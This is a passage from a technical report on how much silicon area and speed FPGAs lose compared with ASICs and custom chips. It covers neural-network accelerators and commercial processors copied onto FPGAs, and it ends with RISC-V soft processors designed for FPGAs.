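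To match the ASIC's throughput, the FPGA needs on average 8.7 × 4.3 ≈ 38 times the silicon, ranging from 22 times for the Intel-DLA-like accelerator on VGG-16 to 52 times for the Chain-NN-like one on ResNet-50. The corresponding figures from Kuon and Rose's averages are 119 for soft logic and 54 for circuits with both memories and DSP blocks, so the gap is smaller for circuits made of multipliers.

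### How a memory bottleneck hides the gap

The speed ratio falls to 2.0 with the shared memory specification because both chips have to wait for the same data. Suppose the FPGA spends 5 milliseconds (ms) loading a network's weights and then 10 ms computing, for a total of 15 ms. An ASIC that still computes 4.3 times as fast needs 10/4.3 + 5 = 7.3 ms, so it is only about twice as fast overall. Its multipliers are idle while the weights load, which is most of that time.

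Loading weights can take so long that an ASIC is little faster than an FPGA, as happened with AlexNet. The network has roughly 60 million weights, and 96% of them are in its last three layers, which use each weight only once per image. At one byte per weight, loading them over a 17 GB/s channel takes about 3.4 ms, however fast the multipliers are. The Intel-DLA-like FPGA processed an image in 4.5 ms, and the ASIC was 1.15 times as fast, so it took 3.9 ms. On ResNet-50, the Chain-NN-like FPGA took 143.5 ms per image because it handles that network's many 1 × 1 convolutions badly. Loading data took up little of that time, so the ASIC was still 5.4 times as fast.

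Processing images in batches reduces the time spent waiting for weights, since one load of weights serves the whole batch. With batches of 96 images, the Intel-DLA-like FPGA's throughput rose 4.2-fold on AlexNet and 1.8-fold on VGG-16. It hardly changed on ResNet-50, which has only one small layer of the kind that uses each weight once. Large batches should therefore bring the speed ratio back up toward the ratio for unlimited memory.

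Boutros and colleagues treat the two speed ratios as lower and upper bounds for different memory systems, and consider the ratio for unlimited memory the better measure of how much speed FPGAs lose by being programmable. It is also the safer ratio for estimating how much computing FPGAs could supply. Two FPGAs can match one ASIC at a ratio of 2.0, but they need two memory channels, and an ASIC with a second channel would be faster again.

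Large language models run into this limit even more often. To generate text for one user, a model has to read nearly all its weights for every token (a word or piece of a word). *Pushing up to the Limit of Memory Bandwidth and Capacity Utilization* (2025) describes a language-model accelerator built on a small FPGA. The accelerator's speed depends entirely on memory bandwidth, and it used only 24% of the chip's DSP blocks. For such work, the FPGA's slow arithmetic is little disadvantage against a chip with the same memory.

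GPUs usually have faster memory than FPGAs. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), even the Alveo U280, an FPGA card with fast stacked memory, reads about 460 GB/s from it, while current GPUs reach several terabytes per second. At 460 GB/s, a model with 8 billion one-byte weights could generate at most about 57 tokens per second for one user. An estimate of how well a stock of FPGAs could run language models therefore has to account for memory bandwidth as well as the number of multipliers.

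### Why some blocks lose more area than others

The average of 8.7 combines very different ratios for the parts of an accelerator:

| Part | Area ratio | How the FPGA builds it |
|---|---|---|
| Input and weight buffers | about 3–5 | mostly hard memory blocks |
| Convolution engine | 13–31 | DSP blocks and soft logic |
| Winograd transforms | 26–28 | mostly adders in soft logic |
| Normalization (AlexNet only) | 28–32 | mostly soft logic |

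The buffers do not reach a ratio of 1 because hard memory blocks still need programmable wiring and their fixed sizes leave some of them partly empty.

The convolution engine takes up as much as 60% of an accelerator's FPGA area, and its ratio depends on how much of it fits into the DSP blocks. In the Intel-DLA-like design, which sums its products with the adders inside the DSP blocks, the blocks covered 72% of the engine's logic and the ratio was 13. The ASU-like design needs a separate running total for each of the two multipliers in a block, which the blocks don't support. It uses adders made from soft logic instead, so the DSP blocks covered only 32% of the engine and the ratio was 20. The Chain-NN-like design also has many selector switches made from soft logic, and its ratio was about 29.

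Even a perfect fit would waste some silicon. The DSP blocks multiply 18-bit numbers, so each multiplier is built to combine 18 × 18 = 324 pairs of bits. Multiplying a 16-bit input by an 8-bit weight needs only 16 × 8 = 128 pairs.

The average is as low as 8.7 because buffers make up a large share of the ASIC. For example, suppose 60% of the FPGA area is a convolution engine with an area ratio of 20, 30% is buffers with a ratio of 4, and 10% is other logic with a ratio of 30. The ASIC then needs 0.60/20 + 0.30/4 + 0.10/30 ≈ 0.108 of the FPGA's area, so the overall ratio is about 9. Buffers would fill 69% of that ASIC. An accelerator with less memory would have a higher area ratio.

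### Which way the errors run

Most of the shortcuts in the experiment favor the FPGA. It was a 20 nm chip, one generation ahead of the 28 nm ASICs, so the speed ratio would probably be higher if both used the same process. The FPGA's area is also probably underestimated. The estimate assumes ideal scaling from 65 nm to 28 nm, which shrinks a circuit to (28/65)² ≈ 19% of its original area, but real circuits often shrink less. If the ALM had shrunk only to 25%, the average area ratio would be about 12 instead of 8.7. Every FPGA area in the experiment is a multiple of the ALM's, so this would raise all the area ratios by the same proportion and wouldn't change how the parts compare with each other.

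The corrections to the ASIC speeds also make a large difference, lowering the average speed ratio from 6.1 to 4.3. Some correction is necessary, since the software's first estimate is based on only a guess at the wiring. Boutros and colleagues found that the correction factors stayed consistent across the sizes they tried, but had no full-size layout to check them against.

A larger problem in comparing FPGAs with real AI chips is that these ASICs copy designs tuned for an FPGA. Even the Chain-NN-like design, which began as an ASIC, had its number of multipliers set by what the Arria 10 could hold. A team designing an ASIC from the start could fit in far more multipliers and connect them differently. Boutros and colleagues note that Google's Tensor Processing Unit, an ASIC for neural networks, has almost 17 times as many multiply-accumulate units as Microsoft's Catapult V1, an FPGA system,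 and runs at 3.5 times the clock speed. Its peak rate is therefore about 60 times as high, though this comparison doesn't account for silicon area or the systems' different purposes.

On the other hand, this experiment may overstate how much more area an FPGA needs. An ASIC has to run networks that nobody had invented when it was designed, so it carries circuits that any one network may not need, while the owner of an FPGA can load a circuit made for one network and replace it later. The experiment's ASIC for AlexNet contained only what AlexNet needs, which makes it smaller than a useful product would be. *Evaluating Computing Platforms for Sustainability* relies on this argument when it assumes that an FPGA needs only 4 times the area and 3 times the power of an ASIC with equal performance on neural networks. The comparable area figure from Boutros and colleagues is 38 times. The factor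 of 4 comes from a single 2021 thesis, so it seems too optimistic to use as a general conversion rate, but 38 could well be too high for someone who often switches between unusual networks.

### Proposed changes to FPGAs

Boutros and colleagues ran the experiment to find out what FPGA makers should change, and they suggest several things:

- Add more DSP blocks. Most of the designs used nearly all of them, yet the blocks take up only about 5% of the core area even on an FPGA meant for signal processing.
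- Let the two adders in a DSP block keep separate running totals, as the ASU-like design needs, or add a small shift register that lets the block alternate between several totals. Removing features that neural networks don't use, such as stored constants, would free some of the space.
- Build multipliers that can split into several smaller ones for low-precision numbers, without adding more connections to the programmable wiring.
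- Reconsider the sizes of the memory blocks. Joining many blocks into one deep buffer slowed the clock, and so did building thousands of tiny buffers from soft logic.

They did not build or test any of these changes, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap they would close. Other researchers later proposed similar changes. Arora (2023) proposes FPGAs with Tensor Slices, which are hard blocks for deep learning, and with memory blocks that can also compute. *Double Duty* (2025) proposes changing the soft logic so that a circuit can use lookup tables and the adders beside them at the same time. FPGA makers have since put hardened AI blocks into commercial chips.

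### Newer comparisons

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report the same neural-network design on an FPGA and in standard cells, although measuring the gap was not their main purpose. *Efficient Kernel Mapping and Comprehensive System Evaluation of LLM Acceleration* (2025) covers a programmable accelerator running language models. Windhager, Ratschbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Power Spiking Neural Network Acceleration with Differential Time Representation*, built accelerators for spiking networks, whose neurons exchange pulses instead of numbers. Podobas (2026), in *Syn2Logic*, generated a circuit that simulates the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. None of them made a chip, so all the ASIC speeds are software estimates:

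| Design | FPGA process | ASIC process | FPGA clock (MHz) | ASIC clock (MHz) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model accelerator | 7 nm | 28 nm | 145 | 840 | 5.8 |
| Spiking networks, parallel versions | 16 nm | 7 nm (academic model) | 309–334 | 642–985 | 2.0–2.9 |
| Worm nervous system | 10 nm | 7 nm (academic model) | 56 | 127 | 2.3 |

These ratios are hard to compare because the processes differ so much. The language-model accelerator has the largest gap even though its FPGA is several generations newer than the ASIC process. But 145 MHz is slow for a 7 nm FPGA, which suggests that the prototype was not tuned for that chip. When the prototype ran a small model, computing on the accelerator took 27% of the time in one run, and most of the rest went to the host processor and loading data. Making only the computing 5.8 times faster would shorten that run by less than a quarter.

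*Real-Time SiPM Pulse Deconvolution for a High-granularity Dual-readout Calorimeter with Neutral Networks* (2026) compares input rates on an FPGA and an ASIC for a small neural network that processes pulses from a particle detector. The FPGA accepted a new pulse every 1.24 microseconds and the ASIC every 0.2075, a ratio of about 6. The ASIC was faster even though its users can change its weights, while the FPGA's were fixed. But different programs generated the two circuits, which may explain some of the gap.

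Boutros and colleagues did not measure power, but energy figures are available for the spiking networks. The parallel ASIC versions used 27 to 37 times less energy per classification than the FPGA. For smaller versions, which reuse each circuit for several neurons, Windhager and colleagues' figures give a ratio of 18 to 24. These accelerators don't multiply and use no DSP blocks, so the most comparable earlier figure is Kuon and Rose's dynamic power ratio of 14 for soft logic. The newer ASIC process probably explains part of the difference. Leakage may also contribute, since the whole FPGA was switched on even though one of the parallel designs used only a fifth of its lookup tables.

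## Commercial processors copied onto FPGAs

Neural-network accelerators do comparatively well on an FPGA because much of their area is multipliers and memories, which FPGAs provide as hard blocks. General-purpose processors need only a few multipliers. Much of their logic decodes instructions, decides which ones can run and moves numbers between units, and FPGAs have no hard blocks for these jobs. *Comparing FPGA vs. Custom CMOS and the Impact on Processor Microarchitecture* (Wong, Betz and Rose, 2011) compared four commercial processors with FPGA versions of the same designs. The FPGA versions took up 17 to 27 times the silicon area, and those with usable timing were 18 to 26 times slower. An extended version, *Quantifying the Gap Between FPGA and Custom CMOS to Aid Microarchitectural Design* (2014), kept these figures and measured more of the circuits that make up processors.

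### Four processors

Two of the processors, the UltraSPARC T1 and T2, are server chips from Sun Microsystems, which released their source code under the name OpenSPARC. Each T1 core switches between four programs or threads, and each T2 core between eight. The other two are from Intel. The Atom is a low-power processor that can start two instructions per clock cycle but must start them in program order. The Nehalem is much faster and works out of order, starting later instructions early if their inputs are ready.

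Wong and colleagues compiled one T1 core and one T2 core for the Stratix III, a 65 nm Altera FPGA. They first removed features that only a manufactured chip needs, such as scan chains. Intel does not publish the source code for the Atom and Nehalem, so they relied on two other groups' papers about fitting these cores onto Virtex-5 FPGAs, also 65 nm chips. Those papers gave the area only as a share of the largest Virtex-5: 85% for the Atom and roughly 300% for the Nehalem. Wong and colleagues assumed that the largest Virtex-5 has the same core area as the largest Stratix III, 412 square millimeters.

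They measured the areas of the custom versions on photographs of the chips, counting only what the FPGA versions also contained, and used the highest clock speed sold for each. They then converted everything to 65 nm, assuming that each process generation halves the area and shortens delays by about a fifth. For instance, the T1 ran at 1.4 GHz on a 90 nm process, which converts to 1.8 GHz at 65 nm.

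| Core | Custom clock (MHz) | Custom area (mm²) | FPGA clock (MHz) | FPGA area (mm²) | Delay ratio | Area ratio | Area × delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraSPARC T1 | 1,800 | 6.0 | 79 | 100 | 23 | 17 | 391 |
| UltraSPARC T2 | 1,600 | 11.7 | 88 | 294 | 18 | 25 | 450 |
| Atom | over 1,300 | 12.8 | 50 | 350 | 26 | 27 | 702 |
| Nehalem | 3,000 | 51 | – | 1,240 | – | 24 | – |

The last column is the product of the two ratios and averages about 500. Copies of a hard processor on FPGAs therefore need hundreds of times the silicon to match its throughput, compared with 119 times for Kuon and Rose's soft-logic circuits. A single program that can't be divided runs 18 to 26 times slower, no matter how many FPGAs are available.

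The T2 figures are the most reliable because Sun made that chip at 65 nm, so the figures needed no conversion. The Atom figures are the least certain, since the FPGA area is a guess based on a percentage and the custom clock speed is only a minimum. If real chips shrink by less than half per generation, the area ratios for the two 45 nm Intel cores are too low and the one for the 90 nm T1 is too high. Wong and colleagues also think all the ratios may be slightly too high, because the FPGA versions got less design effort than the originals.

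### Cores that barely fit, or don't

The group that put the Nehalem core on FPGAs had to spread it over five of them. Signals between chips pass through the chips' pins, and the core had too many of these signals to give each its own connection, so they shared connections, one at a time. Waiting for these connections limited the whole core to 520 kHz. Dividing 3 GHz by that speed would give a delay ratio of about 5,800, but Wong and colleagues left this ratio out because it would mostly measure the wait for the pins rather than the speed of the logic on an FPGA. If the Nehalem had fit on one chip and slowed down as much as the other processors, its combined ratio would have been between 430 and 620.

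That Nehalem ran at only 520 kHz, though. A copied core needs to fit on one FPGA, or at least be divided where few signals cross between the parts.

A core that fits can still leave much of the chip unused. The T2 core takes up 93% of the soft logic on the largest Stratix III, which leaves no room for a second core. But it takes up only 71% of the chip's core area, because it uses few of the memories and none of the DSP blocks. Counting the whole 412 square millimeters raises the area ratio from 25 to 35 and the combined ratio to about 630.

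The T1 is small enough that three cores would fill 96% of the soft logic. The original chip had eight cores at 1.4 GHz, so equaling it would take

(8 × 1,400 MHz) / (3 × 79 MHz) ≈ 47

of the largest FPGAs made on the next process generation. This ignores the parts that the cores share, and it assumes that the clock doesn't slow down on such a crowded chip.

### Why the slowdown is larger than against standard cells

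Kuon and Rose's average delay ratios were all below 5. The ratios for processors are much larger mostly because Wong and colleagues compared the FPGA with commercial processors, which at the time used full-custom circuits. Earlier studies found such circuits to be 3 to 8 times as fast as standard cells. Multiplying that advantage by a ratio of 3.0 to 3.5 between FPGAs and standard cells gives 9 to 28, and the measured 18 to 26 lies in the upper part of that range.

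Some of the speed came from manufacturing. Wong and colleagues note that Intel's 65 nm transistors carried up to 1.46 milliamps per micrometer of width at 1.2 volts, while those of TSMC, which makes chips for other companies, carried 1.01 at 1.0 volts. Fast processors also have larger power budgets than FPGAs.

The multiplication is only a rough check, because the factor of 3 to 8 includes differences in how engineers organize a design. Chinnery, in *High Performance and Low Power Design Techniques for ASIC and Custom*, estimates that organization alone can make a typical standard-cell chip up to 2.1 times slower. Wong and colleagues compared FPGA and custom versions with the same organization, so this factor should not appear in their ratios. Their ratios were still near the top of the range, which suggests that these processors suit an FPGA worse than Kuon and Rose's circuits do.

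The gap between custom and standard-cell chips has also narrowed. In 2001, Chinnery, Nikolić and Keutzer wrote in *Achieving 550 MHz in an ASIC Methodology* that good standard-cell designs were typically two to five times slower than handcrafted ones. By 2013, Chinnery put the gap below a factor of two. Toshiba, for example, rebuilt a processor from the Cell chip almost entirely with automated tools. The rebuilt processor ran at 4 GHz on a 65 nm process, 12.5% faster than the custom version, and took up 30% less area. Most processors that an FPGA would have to replace today are probably closer to standard-cell designs than to the custom chips in Wong and colleagues' comparison. Multiplying a ratio of 3.4 to 4.6 by a gap of two would give a delay ratio of about 7 to 9.

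The area ratio is only 17 to 27, although full-custom layouts are also denser, which might be expected to raise it well above 35. Wong and colleagues attribute the lower figure to designers who made their processors larger to make them faster.

### Which parts of a processor suit an FPGA

To find out where the area and time go, Wong and colleagues built the typical parts of a processor on the Stratix III and compared each with published custom designs. These are Wong and colleagues' 2014 figures:

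| Part | Delay ratio | Area ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Large memory | 7–10 | 2–5 |
| Adder | 15–20 | 4.5–7 |
| Multiplier | 17–22 | 4.5–7 |
| Register file with two write ports, in hard memory blocks | 9 | 12 |
| The same register file in soft logic | 15 | 179 |
| Content-addressable memory | 14 | 100–210 |
| Multiplexer | 20–75 | over 100 |

The area ratios vary by a factor of about a hundred and the delay ratios by about ten. Hard blocks save a lot of area but not much time, as Kuon and Rose also found.

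**Memories.** A hard memory block contains ordinary memory cells, so it loses little area. Every block on the Stratix III has two ports, which let two circuits use it at once, and Wong and colleagues attribute about half of the density gap to the second port. The ratio of 2 to 5 applies only to memories that fill their blocks. The largest blocks hold 244 kilobits per square millimeter, while memory built from registers and lookup tables holds 0.76 kilobits per square millimeter.

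**Adders.** FPGAs have compact, dedicated wiring for carries, but the carry still has to pass through every bit in turn. On the Stratix III, a 32-bit addition takes 1.7 nanoseconds, a 64-bit one 2.7 and a 108-bit one 4.1, so each extra bit adds about 0.03 nanoseconds. Custom adders can work out the carries for groups of bits in parallel, so their delay grows much more slowly with width. Doing the same in soft logic makes the adder bigger and usually slower, because the extra logic can't use the dedicated wiring.

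DSP blocks keep the area ratio low for multipliers. But multiplying two 54-bit numbers takes 8.8 nanoseconds on the FPGA, compared with 0.41 nanoseconds in one of IBM's custom designs. The custom multipliers also divide the work into three or four stages, so they can start new multiplications more often than DSP blocks, which have only two.

**Multiplexers.** In a custom chip, a multiplexer that selects one of two inputs needs a few transistors and takes about 3 picoseconds. An FPGA has to use a lookup table, with all its memory cells and wiring, and takes 210 picoseconds. This comparison overstates the FPGA's disadvantage, because software can often fit a small multiplexer into a table that already does something else. A fairer test is the shifter from Intel's Pentium 4, which consists mostly of multiplexers and was 20 times slower on the FPGA.

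Wong and colleagues had little published data on the area of multiplexers, so they copied one of the FPGA's own parts, the ALM, which is a custom circuit made mostly of multiplexers. Building the equivalent of one ALM took 52 ALMs. The copy did not include the wiring between logic blocks, which takes up about half of an FPGA's core, so they doubled the ratio to 104. Including the configuration memory, which they also left out, would raise the ratio further.

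**Content-addressable memories.** A content-addressable memory (CAM) compares a given value with all its entries at once and reports which ones match, whereas an ordinary memory returns whatever is stored at a given address. Processors use small CAMs to translate memory addresses and to track which instructions are ready to run. A custom CAM cell has 9 to 11 transistors, compared with 6 for an ordinary memory cell. The Stratix III has no hard block for CAMs, so each bit needs a register and some comparison logic. Most of the wasted area comes from the registers, since CAMs built in soft logic hold about as many bits per square millimeter as ordinary memories built in soft logic.

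Designers can instead use hard memory blocks, with the value to search for as the address. Each row of the memory has one bit per entry, which shows whether that entry matches. Storing 64 entries of 8 bits each takes 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 rows of 64 bits, or 16,384 bits of memory for 512 bits of data. One such design was still 2.4 times as dense as soft logic. But changing an entry takes two clock cycles, one to erase the old value and one to add the new one, which is too slow for the most critical parts of a processor.

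**Register files.** A processor keeps the numbers it is working on in a small memory called the register file. If it runs two instructions per cycle, it may have to read four numbers and write two at the same time. Hard memory blocks have only two ports, and the cost depends on how the designer gets around this. For a file of 256 numbers with 32 bits each:

- With two reads and one write per cycle, two copies of the memory are enough. Every write goes to both copies, and each copy handles one of the reads. The area ratio is only 2.8, partly because extra ports make a custom memory larger as well.
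- With four reads and two writes, copying alone no longer works, because the two writes would go to different copies and the copies would disagree. Each write port can have its own set of copies, with a table to record which set has the newest version of each number. This takes eight memory blocks, and the area ratio is 12. The blocks take up only about a quarter of that area, and most of the rest is the table and the multiplexers that it controls.
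- A file made entirely of soft logic has an area ratio of 179. It would take up about 32 square millimeters, or nearly a third as much as the whole T1 core.

In the 2011 version, the register file held only 64 numbers, and the three ratios were 7, 23 and 143. A smaller file uses hard blocks less efficiently because it leaves most of each block empty.

A short wire on the FPGA is about 9 times slower than a custom wire of the same length, but a very long one is only about twice as slow. A processor takes up about 23 times as much area on an FPGA as on a custom chip, so its signals have to travel √23 ≈ 4.8 times as far. Allowing for that, Wong and colleagues estimate delay ratios of 20 for short wires and 9 for long ones. Because the ratio is lower for long wires, an FPGA processor has less reason to be divided into small clusters that rarely communicate.

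### What this means for out-of-order processors

Out-of-order processors rely on several of the parts that FPGAs handle worst. The scheduler, which holds instructions until their inputs are ready, is usually a CAM that compares the label of each arriving result with the labels that all the waiting instructions need. Multiplexers carry results directly from one arithmetic unit to another, and the register file needs many ports. Designers have therefore tended to expect out-of-order processors to waste an unusual amount of area on FPGAs.

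But the Nehalem's area ratio was 24, about the same as for the simpler processors. Wong and colleagues suggest this is because CAMs take up only a small part of even a complex core. CAMs also use a lot of power, so Intel already had good reason to keep them small. The Nehalem is only one processor, and they knew its area only as "roughly 300%" of a chip, so this is weak evidence that out-of-order designs generally do as well as simple ones.

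The part ratios suggest how to adapt such a processor to an FPGA. Older Intel designs, including the Nehalem, copy input values into the scheduler while an instruction waits. Other processors keep all values in one large register file and store only their labels in the scheduler. Wong and colleagues recommend this arrangement because it moves data out of the CAM, where each bit takes up a lot of area, into ordinary memory. The scheduler should also be small. The list of unfinished instructions can be long, since it fits in memory blocks that would otherwise be partly empty. Caches can be large for the same reason, as long as looking up an address doesn't require a CAM.

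FPGA processors should also divide their work into more stages than custom chips do. Each added stage shortens the clock cycle but adds the delay of one more register. The best number of stages is proportional to √(t<sub>p</sub>/t<sub>o</sub>), where t<sub>p</sub> is the total delay of the logic and t<sub>o</sub> is the delay of a register. On an FPGA, t<sub>p</sub> is about 22 times as long as in custom silicon but t<sub>o</sub> is only 15 times as long, so the best number of stages should be √(22/15) ≈ 1.2 times as high.

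A newer comparison in silicon suggests how much out-of-order execution might help. *Ramping Up Open-Source RISC-V Cores* (Fu, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2025) laid out two open processors on the same 22 nm process: CVA6, which starts one instruction at a time in order, and C910, an out-of-order processor from Alibaba. Both use RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone can implement for free. The C910 core was 75% larger but completed 2.2 times as many instructions per clock cycle. If moving from silicon to an FPGA increases area by the same factor for both cores, and delay by the same factor for both, the out-of-order core would also do more work per square millimeter on an FPGA. Fu and colleagues ran Linux on a C910 on an FPGA, but they designed their comparison for silicon.

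### Programs that wait for memory lose less

The delay ratio compares clock speeds, but programs don't always slow down in proportion, because FPGAs and hard processors use the same kinds of external memory chips. Wong and colleagues put the time to read from external memory at 85 nanoseconds on an FPGA and 55 to 65 on Intel systems, a ratio of about 1.4. An 85-nanosecond read takes about 7 clock cycles at 79 MHz, while a 60-nanosecond read takes 108 cycles at 1.8 GHz.

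Suppose a hard processor spends half its time computing and half waiting for memory. With a delay ratio of 22 for the computing, the FPGA version takes

0.5 × 22 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 11.7

times as long, so it loses only about half as much speed as the clock ratio suggests. Programs whose data fits in the processor's caches would see nearly the full factor of 22. The hard processor could also lose some of its disadvantage by fetching data before a program needs it, or by working on other instructions in the meantime.

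### Newer processors

The newer evidence consists mostly of clock speeds, often from different groups and different processes. *JuxtaPiton* (2018) reports that the same T1 design reached 109 MHz on a Kintex-7, a 28 nm FPGA, only 38% more than on the 65 nm Stratix III. The slowest path ran through the table that translates data addresses, a kind of structure that processors often build as a CAM. Replacing the core with PicoRV32, which uses about a thirtieth of the lookup tables, raised the clock speed only to 114 MHz, because a cache outside the core then limited it.

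BOOM, an out-of-order RISC-V processor from Berkeley, is a more recent design meant mainly for custom chips. Berkeley Architecture Research reports that it runs at just over 90 MHz on Amazon's cloud FPGAs. UC Berkeley made a 28 nm test chip with a BOOM core, which ran at 1.0 GHz at 0.9 volts. That gives a delay ratio of about 11, half of what Wong and colleagues found. But a commercial team could presumably have made the test chip faster, since it was an academic project built partly to study low-voltage operation.

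These ratios depend on which silicon version is used. *CVA6's Data cache* (2022) gives a top speed of 1.7 GHz for CVA6 on a 22 nm process, while *CVA6S+* (2025) estimates 1.09 GHz for a 32-bit version. For the same FPGA clock speed, the first figure would give a delay ratio more than 50% higher than the second.

The lowest ratio comes from Darvishi's simple RISC-V core, which ran about 3.7 times as fast in 7 nm standard cells as on a 20 nm FPGA, assuming typical silicon. With slow silicon, the ASIC reached 1.63 GHz instead of 1.85 GHz, which lowers the ratio to 3.3. Unlike Wong and colleagues, Darvishi compared the FPGA with standard cells, and the core is far simpler than a commercial server processor.

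The critical path was in the same place on both chips, where the arithmetic unit passes its results to the memory stage. It took 1.96 nanoseconds on the FPGA and 0.54 in the ASIC. If wiring made up Darvishi's average share of the delay, 68% on the FPGA and 27% in the ASIC, it took about 1.33 nanoseconds on the FPGA and 0.15 in the ASIC, a ratio of 9. The rest of the path was 1.6 times slower on the FPGA. By this estimate, wiring accounts for more than four fifths of the difference in delay.

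The FPGA's wiring also makes its speed less predictable. Darvishi ran the placement and routing software thirty times with different random starting points, and the same core's speed ranged from 472 to 510 MHz.

The average on the FPGA, 493 MHz, is high for a soft processor. FPGA makers' own soft processors typically run at about 300 MHz, and Darvishi did no tuning for the FPGA. The core's small instruction set and on-chip memory probably help, and I would not expect a processor that runs ordinary operating systems to come close to this speed.

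### How fast chip makers' prototypes run

Chip makers routinely copy unfinished processors onto FPGAs so that programmers can start writing software before the factory delivers the first chips. These prototypes show what happens when a large modern design goes onto FPGAs with few changes.

Synopsys, which sells FPGA systems for this purpose, advertises speeds in the tens of megahertz for its HAPS-200, which scales from one FPGA to several racks. Only circuits for external interfaces reach 400 MHz or more. Narendra Konda, a vice president of hardware engineering at NVIDIA, says in a testimonial for Synopsys that NVIDIA reached 50 MHz with the HAPS-200. S2C says the developers of XiangShan, an open out-of-order RISC-V processor, also ran their whole system at 50 MHz on FPGA hardware it supplied.

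That is almost a hundred times as fast as the Nehalem on its five FPGAs. But a 50 MHz prototype of a 2 GHz chip is still 40 times slower than the chip itself, and it may need many FPGAs. The prototype has to behave exactly like the future product, so its engineers can't remove the parts that suit an FPGA badly, although someone who only wanted computing power could remove them.

They would also need a design to copy. Intel and NVIDIA have the source code for their own processors, but an outsider would have to start from an open design, such as OpenSPARC, CVA6, BOOM, C910 or XiangShan. All of these were designed with custom chips in mind. A core designed for the FPGA can run much faster. *Minimum RISC-V* (Langhammer, Pasca and Baeckler, 2026) describes one that reached 775 MHz and takes up as few as 170 ALMs.

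## Processors designed for FPGAs

A designer who starts from the FPGA can avoid the structures that make commercial processors so slow when copied onto one. Wong (2017), in *A Superscalar Out-of-Order x86 Soft Processor for FPGA*, a doctoral thesis, did this for a processor that runs the same x86 software as Intel's chips. The speeds here are for SPECint2000, a benchmark of ordinary integer programs such as a compiler and a file compressor, with Wong's processor set to 1:

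| Processor | Process | Clock (MHz) | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atom copied onto an FPGA | 65 nm | 50 | 0.15 |
| Nios II/f, Altera's fastest soft processor at the time | 40 nm | 245 | 0.45 |
| Wong's soft processor | 40 nm | 200 | 1 |
| Arm Cortex-A9, a hard processor on an FPGA chip | 28 nm | 800 | 2.8 |
| Atom, hard | 45 nm | 1,600 | 4.9 |
| Haswell, an Intel desktop processor, hard | 22 nm | 4,300 | 48.7 |

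The hard Atom is about 33 times as fast as its FPGA copy but only 5 times as fast as Wong's processor. Wong's design is also much smaller, using about 28,500 ALMs compared with 176,000 lookup tables for the copied Atom.

Not all of this improvement comes from better design. Wong used a newer FPGA, and the engineers who copied the Atom wanted to reproduce it accurately, not to make it fast. Wong's figures are also projections, because the thesis has finished circuits for some parts, including the scheduler and the arithmetic units, but none for branch prediction or retiring completed instructions. The 200 MHz is the speed of the memory system, the slowest part that has a circuit. Still, the change from 33 to 5 is large enough that designing for the FPGA probably recovers a good part of the loss.

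### Clock speed and cycles per instruction

A program's running time is

time = instructions × CPI / clock speed,

where CPI is the average number of clock cycles per instruction. Dividing a processor's work into more stages raises the clock speed, but it usually raises CPI too. Ben Abdelhamid (2024), in *Boosting the efficiency of RISC-V cores*, gives an example. Suppose a processor normally finishes one instruction per cycle, but one instruction in five is a branch that it predicts wrongly, and each mistake wastes five cycles. Its CPI is then 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2, and programs take twice as long.

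The FPGA makers' own soft processors show that clock speed can be misleading. Altera's current family, Nios V, uses the RISC-V instruction set. Its smallest member, the Nios V/c, takes up 336 ALMs and reaches 675 MHz on an Agilex 5, a recent mid-range FPGA, but it executes each instruction in several steps and needs nearly 7 clock cycles per instruction. The Nios V/m takes up about 1,500 ALMs and reaches only 492 MHz, but may need fewer cycles per instruction. AMD's equivalent, MicroBlaze V, takes up 823 to 1,765 lookup tables in its minimal configuration, depending on the number of pipeline stages and optional features.

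In 2019, Heinz, Lavan and colleagues published a catalog of seven open RISC-V processors and tested them on real FPGAs. PicoRV32 had one of the two highest clock speeds but did the least work per cycle. Taiga, which was designed mainly for FPGAs, did the most. It scored 2.53 per megahertz on CoreMark, a small benchmark for embedded processors, while the runner-up scored 1.4. Taiga was also hardly larger than PicoRV32. SweRV, a Western Digital core that can start two instructions per cycle and has a nine-stage pipeline, used over six times as many lookup tables as Taiga and scored far lower. The test setup partly explains the low score, since SweRV can run about five times faster from its own instruction memory.

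The next table has newer or more capable processors. The last column is the clock speed multiplied by CoreMark per megahertz:

| Processor | FPGA | Clock (MHz) | CoreMark per MHz | CoreMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nios V, non-pipelined | Agilex 7 | 433 | 0.173 | 75 |
| CVA6 | Virtex UltraScale+ | 112 | 2.08 | 233 |
| SHAKTI C-Class | Virtex UltraScale+ | 136 | 2.84 | 386 |
| BOOM | Virtex UltraScale+ | 88 | 6.25 | 550 |
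| Rocket | Virtex UltraScale+ | 198 | 2.94 | 582 |
| NaxRiscv, 64-bit | Artix 7 | 137 | 4.94 | 677 |

The Nios V figures come from Intel, which owned Altera when it published them, and the NaxRiscv figures from SpinalHDL's *Performance and Area*. The other four processors can all run Linux. *A Comparative Survey of Open-Source Application-Class RISC-V Processor Implementations* (Dörflinger, Albers and colleagues, 2021) tested them with the same cache sizes on the same 16 nm FPGA, and also synthesized them for a 22 nm standard-cell process. The ASIC versions were 4.1 times as fast as the FPGA versions for Rocket, 5.0 for SHAKTI, 6.6 for CVA6 and 10.7 for BOOM. The ASIC speeds are estimates from before placement and routing, so real chips might be slower, though the estimates already assume slow silicon.

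BOOM is the only out-of-order processor of these four, and it loses the most by moving to an FPGA. In standard cells it was the fastest of the four. On the FPGA, Rocket was slightly faster than BOOM on CoreMark and about 50% faster on SPEC CPU2017, a set of larger programs. It did so with a much smaller design, since a complete Rocket system used 55,000 lookup tables and a BOOM system used 261,000. BOOM's clock speed was low partly because it had to be spread over two regions of the FPGA.

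At the other extreme, *A WASM-Subset Stack Architecture for Low-cost FPGAs using Open-Source EDA Flows* (Chakrabarti, 2025) describes a 32-bit processor built on a cheap Gowin FPGA with 8,640 lookup tables. It runs at 27 MHz but executes only 4 to 6 million instructions per second, mainly because it reads its program from slow flash memory. That is enough to run the test program, a pocket calculator. Chakrabarti used only open-source tools, so building a processor on at least some small FPGAs does not require the manufacturer's software.

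### Out-of-order processors that suit an FPGA

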